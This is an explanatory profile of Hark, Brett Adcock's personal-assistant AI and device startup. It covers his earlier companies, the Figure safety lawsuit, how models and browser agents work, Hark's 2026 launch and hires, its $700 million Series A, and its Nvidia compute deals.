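# Hark, Brett Adcock's personal AI and hardware lab

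## Brett Adcock's earlier companies and the technical terms

Hark is a US company that builds AI models, software and devices for a single product, a personal assistant that keeps information about its user between conversations and can start tasks before the user asks. Brett Adcock, who also runs the humanoid-robot maker Figure, founded Hark in 2025 and launched it publicly on 24 March 2026. Hark released its app, Hark Pro, for the web, iPhone and Android on 6 October 2026 and for Mac at the end of that month (Vargas, 2026, *Hark's free AI assistant arrives on Mac*). It had not yet released any hardware when Wong (2026) covered the app's release in *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*, and as of early December it has shown no device.

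Much of Hark's plan is therefore still a promise, and Adcock has made large promises before. He was born in 1986, grew up on a farm in Illinois and studied business at the University of Florida. On his website, he lists four earlier companies, each with a one-line aim, under the motto "I like to build impossible things."

### Vettery and Archer

Vettery, a "talent marketplace matching companies with employees," was the most feasible of Adcock's earlier companies. He and Adam Goldstein founded it in New York in 2013, opened the service in the United States in 2015 and expanded to Britain in May 2018. The staffing company Adecco bought it that year. Vettery later acquired a rival, Hired, and now operates under that name. The product did what its founders said it would. Vettery is the company least like Hark, because a website that matches employers with applicants needs no factory or new kind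 of machine.

Archer Aviation, which the same two men founded in 2018, was a much harder project. It set out to build electric air taxis that take off and land vertically, with a range of up to 100 miles and a top speed of 150 miles per hour. Archer listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021, so public shareholders have helped pay for the development. Eight years after its founding, it is still developing the aircraft. It had about 900 employees in 2025, and its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.6 million. Goldstein is now the chief executive, so Archer's recent progress is weaker evidence about Adcock than its early promises.

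### Figure's money and its robots

Figure is the closest precedent for Hark because Adcock is trying to build both the AI model and the machine at each company. He founded it in 2022 to make general-purpose humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and homes, and hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple.

Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes Figure's early funding. Adcock put in $100 million of his own money, the same amount he later put into Hark. Investors added $70 million in May 2023 and $675 million in February 2024, in a round that valued the company at $2.6 billion. According to *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock by Modern Robotics & A.I., a September 2025 round raised more than $1 billion at a post-money valuation (the value including the new money) of $39 billion. That is fifteen times the February 2024 valuation.

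Sacra puts the total Figure has raised at about $1.9 billion. But according to Koetsier's (2026) summary of the company's own account in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, Figure held more than $2 billion in cash in November 2026. Figure has also been spending for four years, so more money has presumably come in than Sacra's total includes.

It is less clear what Figure's investors have got for their money. In 2024 Adcock told TIME that Figure 02, which the company had unveiled that August, could perform 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. The best-documented test of such claims is at the Spartanburg, South Carolina, plant of BMW, which signed on as Figure's first commercial customer in January 2024.

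In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But BMW spokesman Steve Wilson told Fortune (2025) that a single Figure robot worked in the plant at any one time, practising picking up and putting down parts outside production hours. Sometime in March, the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing the same task. The robot lifted metal parts out of a container with both hands and placed them on a fixture for a different kind of robot to weld.

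Wilson would not say whether BMW had one Figure robot or several that took turns, so there may have been something like a fleet. The phrase "end-to-end operations" is harder to defend. BMW left it to Adcock to explain the difference, and neither he nor Figure answered Fortune's questions.

BMW later published figures more favorable to Adcock. In a June 2026 press release, BMW Group (2026) credited Figure 02 with supporting the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months, or roughly 3,000 a month. The robot inserted sheet-metal parts for welding, which is one of very many steps in building a car. In the release, the head of production control at BMW's Spartanburg plant called the project a pilot, while Adcock called it an 11-month deployment which proved that humanoids "are no longer lab experiments." BMW did not say how many robots were involved. It decided to continue after the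 trial and announced that the successor model, Figure 03, would start a new job there, sorting parts from mixed containers into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them.

Figure's latest numbers are mostly about how many robots it has made. Koetsier reports that by November 2026 it had built its 1,000th Figure 03, at a cost 90% below its predecessor's. In a podcast interview that month, Adcock spoke of "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. This suggests that many of them are at Figure rather than with customers, though Figure has published too little to confirm this. Modern Robotics & A.I. names one other customer, the retail group Catalyst Brands.

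The one useful measure of performance in homes comes from Figure, which reported in September 2026 that robots running Helix 2.5, a version of its AI model, had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%. The trials took place in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the model had not trained. Figure deserves some credit for publishing a result with so many failures. However, no outsider has repeated the test, and the result does not fit well with the 80% to 90% that Adcock claimed for an older robot two years earlier, even allowing for the difference between household chores and "manual tasks".

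Adcock has since said he hopes a Figure robot will do several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, though he stressed that he could not promise it. He has also announced that the design of the next robot, Figure 04, is complete, and compared it to the first iPhone, but gave no date for showing it. The evidence from BMW suggests that Figure may deliver something real, but later or on a smaller scale than he first described.

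### The safety lawsuit

A more serious complaint came from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure abruptly fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, and that it had earlier dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly. Figure fired him in September 2025, the same month as the $39 billion round.

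OODAloop reports that Gruendel says he warned that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull." Gizmodo reports that he also claims in the complaint that he found "no formal safety procedures" and no system for reporting incidents in his first week on the job.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. As of early December 2026, no trial has tested them. The allegations matter for Hark because they concern how a company under Adcock weighs speed against caution, and Hark's product can also do harm, though of a different kind, if released too early.

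### Cover

Adcock started Cover in 2023 to detect weapons in schools. His website promises an "invisible security force field protecting schools from guns." In his forecasts for 2026, which OODAloop's *Science fiction could become reality in 2026* summarised, he expected schools to start testing systems that detect weapons from 20 feet away. Little is public about Cover's funding or about any school that uses its equipment, so the company does not yet count for or against him.

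### Models, training and agents

The same forecasts included one about Hark's own field, that AI would shift to "multimodal memory agents." An assistant with persistent memory keeps information about its user, such as a nut allergy, and uses it in later conversations.

Assistants of this kind run on a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Developers train it by adjusting those numbers little by little until the outputs improve, usually in three stages.

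Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model starts from random numbers and learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Suppose a document contains the words "the train leaves at seven in the morning," and the model, given the text before "morning," assigns that word a probability of 0.2. A common measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. To predict well across trillions of words, the model has to pick up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, without anyone teaching it these directly.

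In mid-training, developers continue to train the finished model on large amounts of data chosen for a purpose. A company that wants its model to use websites might add millions of screenshots, each with a description of the buttons and forms on it. Afterwards the model can tell a search box from a date field, but it may still be poor at carrying out a request. Companies differ on where this stage begins and ends.

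Post-training adapts the model to its job. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as the request "book a table for two on Friday" paired with the right sequence of clicks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the booking many times, a checking program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. This method depends heavily on the check, because a program that checks only whether a booking was made, and not its date, would also reward a booking for the wrong day.

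A company that says it trains its own models may not have pre-trained them. Pre-training a large model is very expensive, and a company can avoid it by starting with a model that another developer has released openly and doing only the later stages of training itself. The result may be very good at one job, but it is less evidence that the company can build a foundation model from scratch.

A multimodal model handles several kinds of input or output. A user might photograph the error code on a dishwasher, ask aloud what it means, and hear a spoken answer. One common way to build such a model is to cut the picture into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers of the same form the model uses for words, so one network can process both. Figure's Helix is a multimodal model that takes in camera images and spoken instructions and produces a robot's movements.

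A chatbot and an agent may run on the same model and differ only in what the surrounding software lets the model do. Wong's example of the errands Hark wants to take over is ordering a cheeseburger from McDonald's for delivery. A chatbot can explain how to place the order, but an agent places it for the user. The software shows the model the current screen, the model chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries out that action and shows the model the new screen. This repeats until the order has gone through or the agent gives up. An agent that uses websites this way is a browser agent, and Hark's is called Handoff.

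The loop makes agents more useful than chatbots but also harder to make reliable, because errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of completing a 30-step task correctly, assuming that the steps are independent and no mistake can be repaired. Real agents may do better because they can often notice a wrong page and go back, but going back does not undo a payment for the wrong meal.

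## From founding to public launch, 2025 to March 2026

The public first heard of Hark in December 2025, when the technology news site The Information reported on a memo from Adcock to Figure's employees and investors. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches new AI lab Harc with $100M of personal capital* (2025) dates the news to 18 December. Adcock had started a second AI company with $100 million of his own money and would run it while remaining Figure's chief executive. The new company's first cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, had started up that Monday. The Information could not learn the cluster's size.

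In the memo, Adcock described the goal as "human-centric" AI that can "think proactively, recursively improve and care deeply about people," according to 9to5Mac's *Mystery AI lab that poached iPhone Air designer revealed* (2026). The most ambitious part is "recursively improve," which in AI research usually means that an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. Adcock may have meant something more modest, such as an assistant that gets better with use. Hark repeated the goal of proactive AI in its launch announcement three months later but dropped recursive improvement.

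### The starting date and the money

Accounts of when Hark began differ by several months. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* puts the founding in late 2025, and 9to5Mac wrote in January 2026 that the startup was a few weeks old. But according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc, a new AI lab building 'personal intelligence'* (2026), the March launch ended "eight months of stealth," which implies a start in late July 2025.

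Adcock was certainly recruiting for something that July. Mike Kalil's *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* reports that he offered "top-of-market pay" to two recruiters who would work directly with him on a "special project." He did not name the project, but Hark is the obvious candidate. He probably began looking for people in the summer and told Figure's staff in December, once Hark had money and computers. The eight-month figure would be weak evidence on its own, because its source, TBPN Digest, which summarises a technology talk show, makes mistakes. It misspells the company's name as "Harc" and at one point gives the nearly $2 billion Figure had raised as Figure's valuation.

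The $100 million is a large sum for a founder to put into a new company, but it is about 0.5% of Adcock's net worth, which Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026) estimates at $19.1 billion. Much of the rest is presumably shares in Figure, which he cannot easily sell. Because he paid for everything himself, no outside investor examined Hark's plans or valued the company before its funding round in May. He may not have intended to pay alone for long. Before the December memo became public, he had advertised for a "Head of Capital Formation" to lead fundraising, though Mike Kalil does not specify for which company.

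### Abidur Chowdhury

Abidur Chowdhury, Hark's best-known employee, left Apple before Hark had a public name. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *The Apple designer who introduced the iPhone Air leaves the company* reported that he had joined an AI startup that Bloomberg could not identify. On 6 January 2026, Bloomberg named the startup as Hark and Chowdhury as its head of design, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Hark Hires Ex-Apple Designer Abidur Chowdhury*. Around the same time, The Information reported that Hark aimed to develop its own devices, which coverage of the December memo had not mentioned.

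Descriptions of Chowdhury's role at Apple vary. In its launch announcement, Hark called him "the lead designer for the iPhone at Apple." Bloomberg, which had spoken to people familiar with his departure, called him an industrial designer who "played a key role in developing the iPhone Air," an unusually thin phone that Apple released in September 2025. Gizmodo's *Figure AI Founder and iPhone Air Designer Team Up* called him "a design lead for the iPhone Air." AppleInsider described him only as one of that phone's designers and found that his LinkedIn profile still listed him as a design engineer at Apple.

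Bloomberg's description is the safest. Molly Anderson headed Apple's design team when Chowdhury left, and none of these outlets credits him with the iPhone as a whole. He trained at Loughborough University in Britain, joined Apple in 2019 and stayed a little over six years. Observer says he also worked on Mac products. He became known outside the company mainly for narrating the roughly two-minute video that introduced the iPhone Air. Apple declined to comment on his departure, so it is hard to say more about how he and his colleagues divided the work.

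Hark had no product to show at its launch, so it had reason to emphasize Chowdhury's hiring, which Gizmodo considered the most remarkable thing about the company. The iPhone Air is a mixed recommendation for him, since reviewers praised its design but Smith (2025) described its sales as disappointing. Sales also depend on price and battery life, and Bloomberg reported that his exit had nothing to do with the phone's reception. Still, Hark will need people to buy a kind of device they do not yet own, and the iPhone Air does not show that Chowdhury can make that happen.

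His own aims for Hark are broad. In the launch announcement, he said that technology "shouldn't demand our constant attention" and that a new interface would "love doing tasks that you don't want to do," leaving people more time for work and company they care about. By October he was more concrete, telling Wong that typing into a chatbot and reading its reply was a "hilarious" way to use AI, and that Hark wanted "almost to build a graphical user interface" for it. These aims conflict somewhat, because a graphical interface is something to look at, while an assistant that needs little attention would have to finish most of its work off screen.

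### The hires

Adcock gave the first staff numbers in another memo to Figure employees, on 6 January. Hark then had 30 engineers, and he wanted 100 people by mid-year, according to the Bloomberg passage in MacDailyNews' *Apple iPhone Air designer joins AI startup Hark* (2026). At the launch on 24 March, Hark said it had more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers. By about May the team had passed 70, according to Jobbi, a small jobs site that cites a post by Adcock on X.

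Hiring had sped up, but Hark still needed almost 30 more people within weeks to meet the January target. By then Adcock was looking to hire 100 more, which would have brought the total to about 170.

Observer names seven of Hark's hires, all from Apple or Meta. David Narajowski and Dave Wilkes had long careers at Apple, where they worked on product development architecture and audio hardware. Mingbo Ma, Xubo Liu, Xianfeng Rui, Kainan Peng and Zhihong Lei came from Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which works on the company's most advanced AI. Hark also hired people from Google, Amazon and Tesla, whom Observer does not name.

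Hark said its AI researchers had worked on training large models, speech systems, infrastructure for multimodal data, and tokenization, which means cutting text or sound into small units that a model can process. Its hardware staff covered mechanical and electrical engineering, firmware (the software built into a device), supply chains and operations, and each had more than ten years' experience with consumer devices. This is a strong set of skills for a new company, but these are many fields for 45 people to cover, and some can have had only one or two specialists.

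According to vacancies listed on Jobbi, Hark was still seeking people in the spring for pre-training and for the computer systems that training runs on, although it had promised its first models for the summer. It was also looking for heads of finance and marketing, roles a company usually needs when it expects to make sales.

### The announcement of 24 March

Hark introduced itself on 24 March 2026 as the maker of "a universal interface between humans and machines." People could request access, but they could not use anything yet. Most of the announcement described what the future assistant would do.

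It would combine speech, text and vision with "contextual awareness." Hark did not define the term, but it probably means taking account of where users are and what they are doing. For instance, an assistant with a camera might detect that its user is in a supermarket and bring up the shopping list.

The assistant's memory would "adapt over time" and cover the user's "preferences, goals, and aspirations." Goals and aspirations are harder to record than a preference for aisle seats, which a user can state once and the software can store. People seldom spell out their goals and often change them. The assistant would have to infer from months of messages and calendar entries that its user is thinking of changing jobs, for example, and it could easily be wrong.

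Hark also promised that its AI would "anticipate needs rather than simply respond to prompts." An ordinary chatbot runs only when the user sends a message. A proactive assistant needs other triggers, such as a new email or a time of day. The software then gives the model the event and stored information about the user, and the model predicts whether the user would welcome a suggestion. Choosing how readily the assistant should interrupt is difficult. If it reviews 200 events a day and wrongly raises 5% of those that need no action, its user gets up to ten pointless interruptions daily. A stricter setting reduces the interruptions, but the assistant also misses some of the flights and bills that the user wanted to hear about. The idea was not new. By October, Wong had seen versions of such suggestions from Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri and Samsung's Galaxy AI.

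The fourth promise was real-time speech. Many voice assistants use one model to turn the user's speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read it aloud. If each takes half a second, the user waits a second and a half, much longer than the usual pause between turns in a conversation. The speech-to-text model also discards the speaker's tone, so the model writing the answer cannot tell a sincere "great" from a sarcastic one. A single model that takes in and produces sound directly can avoid both problems, but it is harder to train. Hark did not say which method it would use. Speech does seem to have been a priority, though. *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices* (Curry, 2026) reports that Adcock told Bloomberg that Hark's first model would concentrate on speech and memory.

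Hark also planned to make devices for these models that could "listen, see, and interact with the world in real time" and let the assistant run continuously through the day. The company did not disclose the devices' shape, price or number, though Adcock told Bloomberg about a "family" of them for the person and the home.

The timetable was equally vague. Models and software would arrive "as soon as this summer," and devices "soon after." Hark just about met the first date by previewing its Handoff agent on 5 August, but its app did not come out until October. "Soon after" sets no specific date, but it had become hard to defend by early December, when Hark had still not shown a device. The schedule was also tight from the start, because Hark said it would pre-train its own models on thousands of Nvidia chips that would not come online until April. That left a few months to complete every stage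 of training and build the software around the model.

### Should one company build everything?

Adcock's main argument for this plan is that personal AI "only becomes possible when the entire stack is built together." The stack consists of the models, software, devices and interfaces. This approach is called vertical integration, in which one company makes the layers of a product itself instead of buying them from others.

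Hark has asserted this more than explained it. In a job advertisement, *Interface Designer*, the company complains that people use today's AI through "chat boxes and decade-old devices," but an old device is not necessarily a bad one. A better reason is that a small device with a small battery cannot run a large model or send video to a data center all day, so its engineers have to choose what it will process, send and ignore. A company that controls both the model and the hardware can shrink the model to fit the chip or choose a more suitable chip.

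Control over access may matter even more. On an iPhone, Apple decides what other companies' apps may do in the background, and they normally cannot read messages in other apps or run the camera unseen. Those limits protect users but hinder an assistant that is supposed to know what its user is doing. Hark could set its own rules on its own device.

The Next Web also argues that integration from the start is the approach most likely to give Hark a product it can defend against rivals. It credits Adcock with having "shipped hardware before, at Archer and Figure." Figure is a fair example, but Archer is still developing its aircraft. The Next Web also overstates the plan when it describes Hark as integrating models with "silicon," since Hark's launch announcement promised devices, not chips of its own design.

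Part of the case against developing the model, device and interface together is that the product may fail if any one of them isn't good enough. If the product needs all three, and each has an independent 60% chance of being good enough, its chance of success is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). These numbers are invented, but the problem is real for a company with 45 employees. Adcock could reply that designing the parts together makes each more likely to work. At 80% each, the overall chance would be about 51%. The dispute is over whether joint design helps enough to make up for dividing a small team's effort.

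The parts also develop at different speeds, since a developer can replace a model overnight but a manufacturer has to settle on cameras, microphones and chips many months before a device goes on sale. A device that Hark designs closely around its first model may work poorly with its third.

Hark also has to compete with smartphones. Curry argues that they already suit AI well, with good cameras, fast processors and screens that are far better for text than a pin or a pair of glasses. People also already own them. Meta sold seven million smart glasses in 2025, a good result for a new kind of device but equal to only about 0.6% of the 1.2 billion smartphones sold that year. Apple and Google control the software on nearly all of those phones and can add a new assistant to many of them with an update, while Hark has to persuade customers one at a time.

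Meta's glasses are also awkward for Adcock's argument because they are one of the few AI devices to have sold well, and Meta did not design the AI model and the hardware together from the start. 9to5Mac attributes much of their success to lucky timing, since the first Ray-Ban glasses came out before the boom in large language models and Meta adapted the second version quickly. Meta also worked with an established eyewear company, EssilorLuxottica, instead of making everything itself.

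Hark's plan to release an app for other companies' phones first weakens the strict claim that personal AI is possible only with the whole stack in place. The company seems to have softened its position slightly. In March it called its integrated approach "essential." In May, *Hark Raises $700M Series A at a $6B Valuation*, the funding announcement on Intel Capital's site, described it as an approach "the company believes is essential." The more modest claim that an assistant would work better on a device made for it is easier to believe, but Hark cannot demonstrate even that without a device.

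### Hark and Figure

It is odd that Adcock has two companies if models and machines belong in one. Figure already had robots with cameras, an AI model that controls them and a team that builds hardware. TBPN Digest raised this issue on launch day and called the logic of a second company "uncertain." Hark's announcement did not mention Figure. Adcock has said he expects the two businesses to grow alongside each other, and Observer reported that they would remain separate.

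In practice, Hark and Figure overlap. According to Jobbi, they share a campus. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adcock on 30 March, reports that the companies would split a data center of Nvidia chips from April and that Figure's robots were already using Hark's voice API. An API lets one program use another company's service, so a robot could presumably send a spoken request to Hark's model and play back the reply. This would make Figure the first known user of Hark's technology, months before the public could try its app.

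Adcock's idea of advanced AI is a reason to bring the companies even closer together. He has described it as a system that talks, remembers, adapts to its user and can "see and touch the world." Hark is working on most of these abilities, but Figure makes the robots that can touch things. TBPN Digest speculates that one assistant might eventually move between devices, so that a person's phone and household robot would share the same memory. The voice service is a small step in that direction, though it would not require two companies.

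A more ordinary explanation is money. Outside investors, including Parkway, Nvidia and Microsoft, own part of Figure and would have owned part of any assistant Adcock developed there. By paying for Hark himself, he could at first keep all of it except any shares he gave to staff. A separate company can also raise its own funds and offer new employees shares that might rise much faster than shares in Figure, which is already highly valued.

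Mike Kalil suggests another motive, that Adcock wants to make money from Figure's data beyond its use in Figure's own robots, but there is little evidence for this. Adcock has not said that he plans to sell the data, and recordings of a robot moving metal parts would do little to train an assistant to book flights. Video and speech from people's homes might be more useful, but using them would raise privacy questions.

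The arrangement gives Adcock a conflict of interest, whatever his reasons for it. He has a say on both sides when the companies divide their computing power, want the same engineer, or set the price, if any, that Figure pays for Hark's voice service. Figure's investors gain nothing directly from a decision that favors Hark unless they also own shares in Hark. Little is public about how the companies settle these matters.

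There is precedent in AI for running two companies. TBPN Digest gives the example of Richard Socher, who also started a separate lab while staying at his original company. But Figure is still maturing and needs Adcock's attention. He has to make its robots reliable enough for people's homes while Hark is trying to finish its first device.

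## The funding round of May 2026 and what it pays for

On 21 May 2026, Hark announced that it had raised more than $700 million at a post-money valuation of $6 billion. The round was its Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Parkway Venture Capital, a New York firm, led the round. The other investors Hark named were Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Intel Capital, Qualcomm Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Brookfield, ARK Invest, Greycroft, Prime Movers Lab, Align Ventures and Tamarack Global. Many of Figure's investors took part. In its press release, Hark called the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it accepted.

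Hark still had no product that the public could use, though its investors had presumably seen more than the public had. In *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive ‘universal’ AI interface* (2026), TechCrunch wrote that perhaps the most notable thing about the round was "how little Hark has revealed about what it is building."

### The overlap with Figure

Parkway already knew Adcock well from investing in Figure. It led the September 2025 round that valued Figure at $39 billion, and DLA Piper (2025), the law firm that advised Parkway, referred to its "series of investments" in the company. Figure's announcement of that round also names seven other Hark investors: Nvidia, Brookfield, Intel Capital, Align, Tamarack, Salesforce and Qualcomm Ventures. The only Hark investors it doesn't name are AMD, ARK, Greycroft and Prime Movers Lab.

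The overlap makes the round a less independent endorsement than it appears from the list of twelve names. An investor with a large stake in Figure has reasons to stay on good terms with Adcock and would not want one of his companies to fail publicly. But these firms have probably seen Figure's accounts and robots up close, and they chose to back him again.

It also eases Adcock's conflict of interest for some investors. A firm that owns shares in both Hark and Figure loses less if he gives Hark an engineer or computing time that Figure could have used. Macquarie Capital, LG Technology Ventures and T-Mobile Ventures invested in Figure's round but are not among Hark's named investors, so they may not have this protection.

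### What the $6 billion means

Investors valued Hark at about $5.3 billion before their investment, based on Adcock, his team and a plan. They put in $700 million for about 11.7% of the company (700 ÷ 6,000). The $5.3 billion valuation was 53 times the $100 million Adcock had committed, or about $75 million for each of Hark's roughly 70 employees at the time.

Forge's *Hark IPO*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists 18,490,978 new shares at $37.86 each. The total is $700.1 million, which matches the announcement. The page also lists a "1.0x" liquidation preference without participation. This means that if another company buys Hark, the new investors can either get their $700 million back before ordinary shareholders receive anything or take their 11.7% of the price.

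This choice protects the investors if Hark does badly. In a sale for $1 billion, their 11.7% would be worth $117 million, so they would take the $700 million instead, leaving at most $300 million for everyone else. Their percentage would be worth more only if the price were above $6 billion. The protection normally ends if a company lists on the stock market, but until then the new shares are safer than those held by Adcock and his staff. The $6 billion figure values every share as if it had this protection, so it somewhat overstates what Hark was worth.

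Forge also lists a much smaller round on 8 July 2025, in which Hark raised $9.6 million from Adcock, ARK Invest and several small funds at a valuation of about $80 million. If this is right, Hark had early backers besides Adcock, though most accounts imply he was the only one, and its valuation rose about 66-fold in ten months. The date is consistent with Adcock's search for recruiters that month.

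Forge's entry on Hark needs some caution. Its share prices and valuations for the two rounds are consistent only if the total number of shares fell by about a third between them. It also wrongly describes Hark as a maker of "communication and connectivity technology" for businesses.

### The Nvidia chips

Hark planned to spend the money on hardware engineers, AI researchers, designers and better computers for training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The computers may be the largest cost. Pre-training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates adjustments to the model, which are then combined. Because the chips exchange results constantly, they need to be close together in one cluster.

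Before its March launch, Hark signed a deal for a cluster of "thousands" of Nvidia B200s, data-center chips from the Blackwell generation. It planned to start using them in April for both pre-training and post-training. Hark did not disclose the exact number, the price or the length of the contract. It is also unclear whether Hark owns the chips. SiliconANGLE describes the cluster as "on-premises," which suggests it is at Hark's own site, but Hark could still be renting it.

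The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported in late April 2026 that renting a B200 cost $4.95 an hour on the Ornn Compute Price Index. At that price, running 1,000 of these chips continuously for a year would cost roughly $43.4 million (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $4.95).

The answer depends heavily on the date and the seller. The same index was only $2.31 in early March. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $5.45 for a group of recent chips that includes both the B200 and a much cheaper graphics card for home computers. *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026), by the cloud company Spheron, lists higher prices for renting without a long commitment, both from Spheron and from Amazon's AWS.

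| Price used | Per chip per hour | 1,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn index, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $20.2 million |
| Ornn index, late April 2026 | $4.95 | $43.4 million |
| Sarı's median for recent chips, November 2026 | $5.45 | $47.7 million |
| Spheron's own price, November 2026 | $10.17 | $89.1 million |
| AWS, June 2026 | $14.24 | $124.7 million |

Hark probably pays close to the lowest prices in the table, because it signed before most of the spring increase and large, long contracts usually come with a discount. If "thousands" of chips means 4,000, which is a guess, the two Ornn prices give a yearly cost of $81 million to $173 million. If Hark also employs 170 people at an average cost of $500,000 each, that adds $85 million a year, and the $700 million would last about 2.7 to 4.2 years.

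That leaves out two large expenses. Hark has to run its models for users, and a popular free app could need many more chips. It also has to pay for tools, parts and assembly before it sells any devices. Hark can afford a serious attempt at its first models, but it would probably need more money to sell devices in large numbers.

Hark has far less to spend than the companies with the most advanced models. Forge lists a $122 billion round for OpenAI and one of $41.3 billion for Anthropic, about 174 and 59 times Hark's Series A. These figures are for money raised, not money spent in 2026, but the gap is so wide that Hark cannot hope to win by training the largest general model. It has to do better on something narrower, such as carrying out errands on websites, or build on models that others have already paid to train.

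### A gigawatt for a small company

In August, Hark announced a much bigger deal, a "multi-year strategic partnership" with Nvidia that includes "gigawatt-scale compute capacity" on Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell. Data centers are often measured by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Hark gave no price, location or starting date.

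Hark clearly cannot pay for the deal's gigawatt of computing capacity with the money it has announced. A B200 uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a gigawatt could run around 500,000 of them. Renting that many at the late-April price would cost about $22 billion a year, or 31 times the whole Series A. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Vera Rubin chips each use more power and do more work. Hark may have an option to add capacity over many years, or it may be relying on other companies to finance the data centers. Until Hark or Nvidia publishes a commitment, the gigawatt is better read as an ambition than as something Hark has bought.

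### Should chip makers fund their customers?

Nvidia is both an investor in Hark and its main known supplier. Such arrangements have become common in AI, and critics worry that the money goes in a circle. If a chip maker invests $50 million in a startup that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker gets its cash back, less the cost of making the chips. It can also report $50 million in new sales while owning part of the startup. If many sales are funded this way, demand for chips looks stronger than it would without the chip makers' own money. And if the startup fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment.

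Nvidia has made several deals that at least partly fit this description. In 2025, it announced an investment in OpenAI and a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for the company. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it would invest $1.5 billion in the developer SB Energy and provide credit support for a data-center campus in Ohio. The campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment, and OpenAI will be the customer for 8 gigawatts of its capacity. The newsletter TLDR Hardware (2026) noted that Nvidia also owns shares in SpaceX, which has said it will build its data centers exclusively on Nvidia hardware.

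In a post defending its support for cloud providers, Nvidia argued that young AI companies have had little access to expensive computing infrastructure, and that even a long-term commitment to use it was often not enough to obtain a loan. Nvidia therefore supports the borrower's credit and takes a share of the revenue. On this view, the revenue share also gives Nvidia a reason to care whether anyone uses the chips.

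Other investors would also carry much of the risk. TLDR Hardware's *Nvidia turns GPUs to assets, Unfenced human-robot interaction, 1-million hours of data* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up financing platforms with six financial firms, including Brookfield, which also invested in Hark, to raise more than $500 billion for data centers. Lenders to such projects need the chips to keep earning money for years, and some evidence suggests they can. The cloud company CoreWeave has a contract through 2029 for Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

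The critics' main question is still whether the people and businesses that use AI will pay enough for it to cover the cost of the chips. If they do, the early investments will look like ordinary support for new customers, but otherwise credit support will have increased Nvidia's losses.

Hark is too small to distort Nvidia's accounts. Even if it spent its entire Series A on Nvidia chips in a single year, that would be less than half a percent of Nvidia's annual sales, which are well over $200 billion. Hark probably did not choose the chips in return for the money, since it had signed for its B200s by 24 March, about two months before it announced Nvidia's investment. But Nvidia was already an investor in Figure, and Hark and Nvidia may have been discussing both deals at once. The size of Nvidia's investment is not public.

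The August partnership looks more like the pattern that worries critics. Its closest parallel is Nvidia's deal with Thinking Machines Lab (2026), the AI company run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The lab announced in March that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" in it and that it had agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with a target of early 2027. Hark's announcement gives no minimum deployment or target date.

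The greater danger for Hark is dependence on one supplier, Nvidia. Hark uses Nvidia's software to train and run its models and to keep the cluster working, and it also uses Nvidia's Nemotron collection of pre-training data. It would have to replace or adapt much of that software if it moved to another company's chips. Nvidia's rivals are among Hark's shareholders, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD in the round, names AMD itself as the investor rather than its venture arm. But Hark has not announced that it will use AMD or Intel chips. Qualcomm, which makes processors for phones and smart glasses, would be a natural supplier for Hark's devices, though neither company has said that Qualcomm will supply them.

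In return, Hark may get chips when others cannot. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI labs find computers, compared renting a cluster in spring 2026 to "trying to buy drugs." The Next Web expected Hark to get chips more easily than most of its peers because Nvidia and AMD both own shares in it. That is plausible, although Nvidia has also invested in much larger customers, which will want the same chips.

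### Money and share price since May

Hark has announced one more investor since the Series A. In August, the phone company AT&T agreed to invest an undisclosed sum and to help with network connections and certification for Hark's future devices, according to ISE Magazine's *AT&T Invests in Hark to Develop AI-Native Consumer Devices*. AT&T, too, could sell a service to a company it partly owns, because Hark wants its devices to work over a cellular network without a phone or Wi-Fi.

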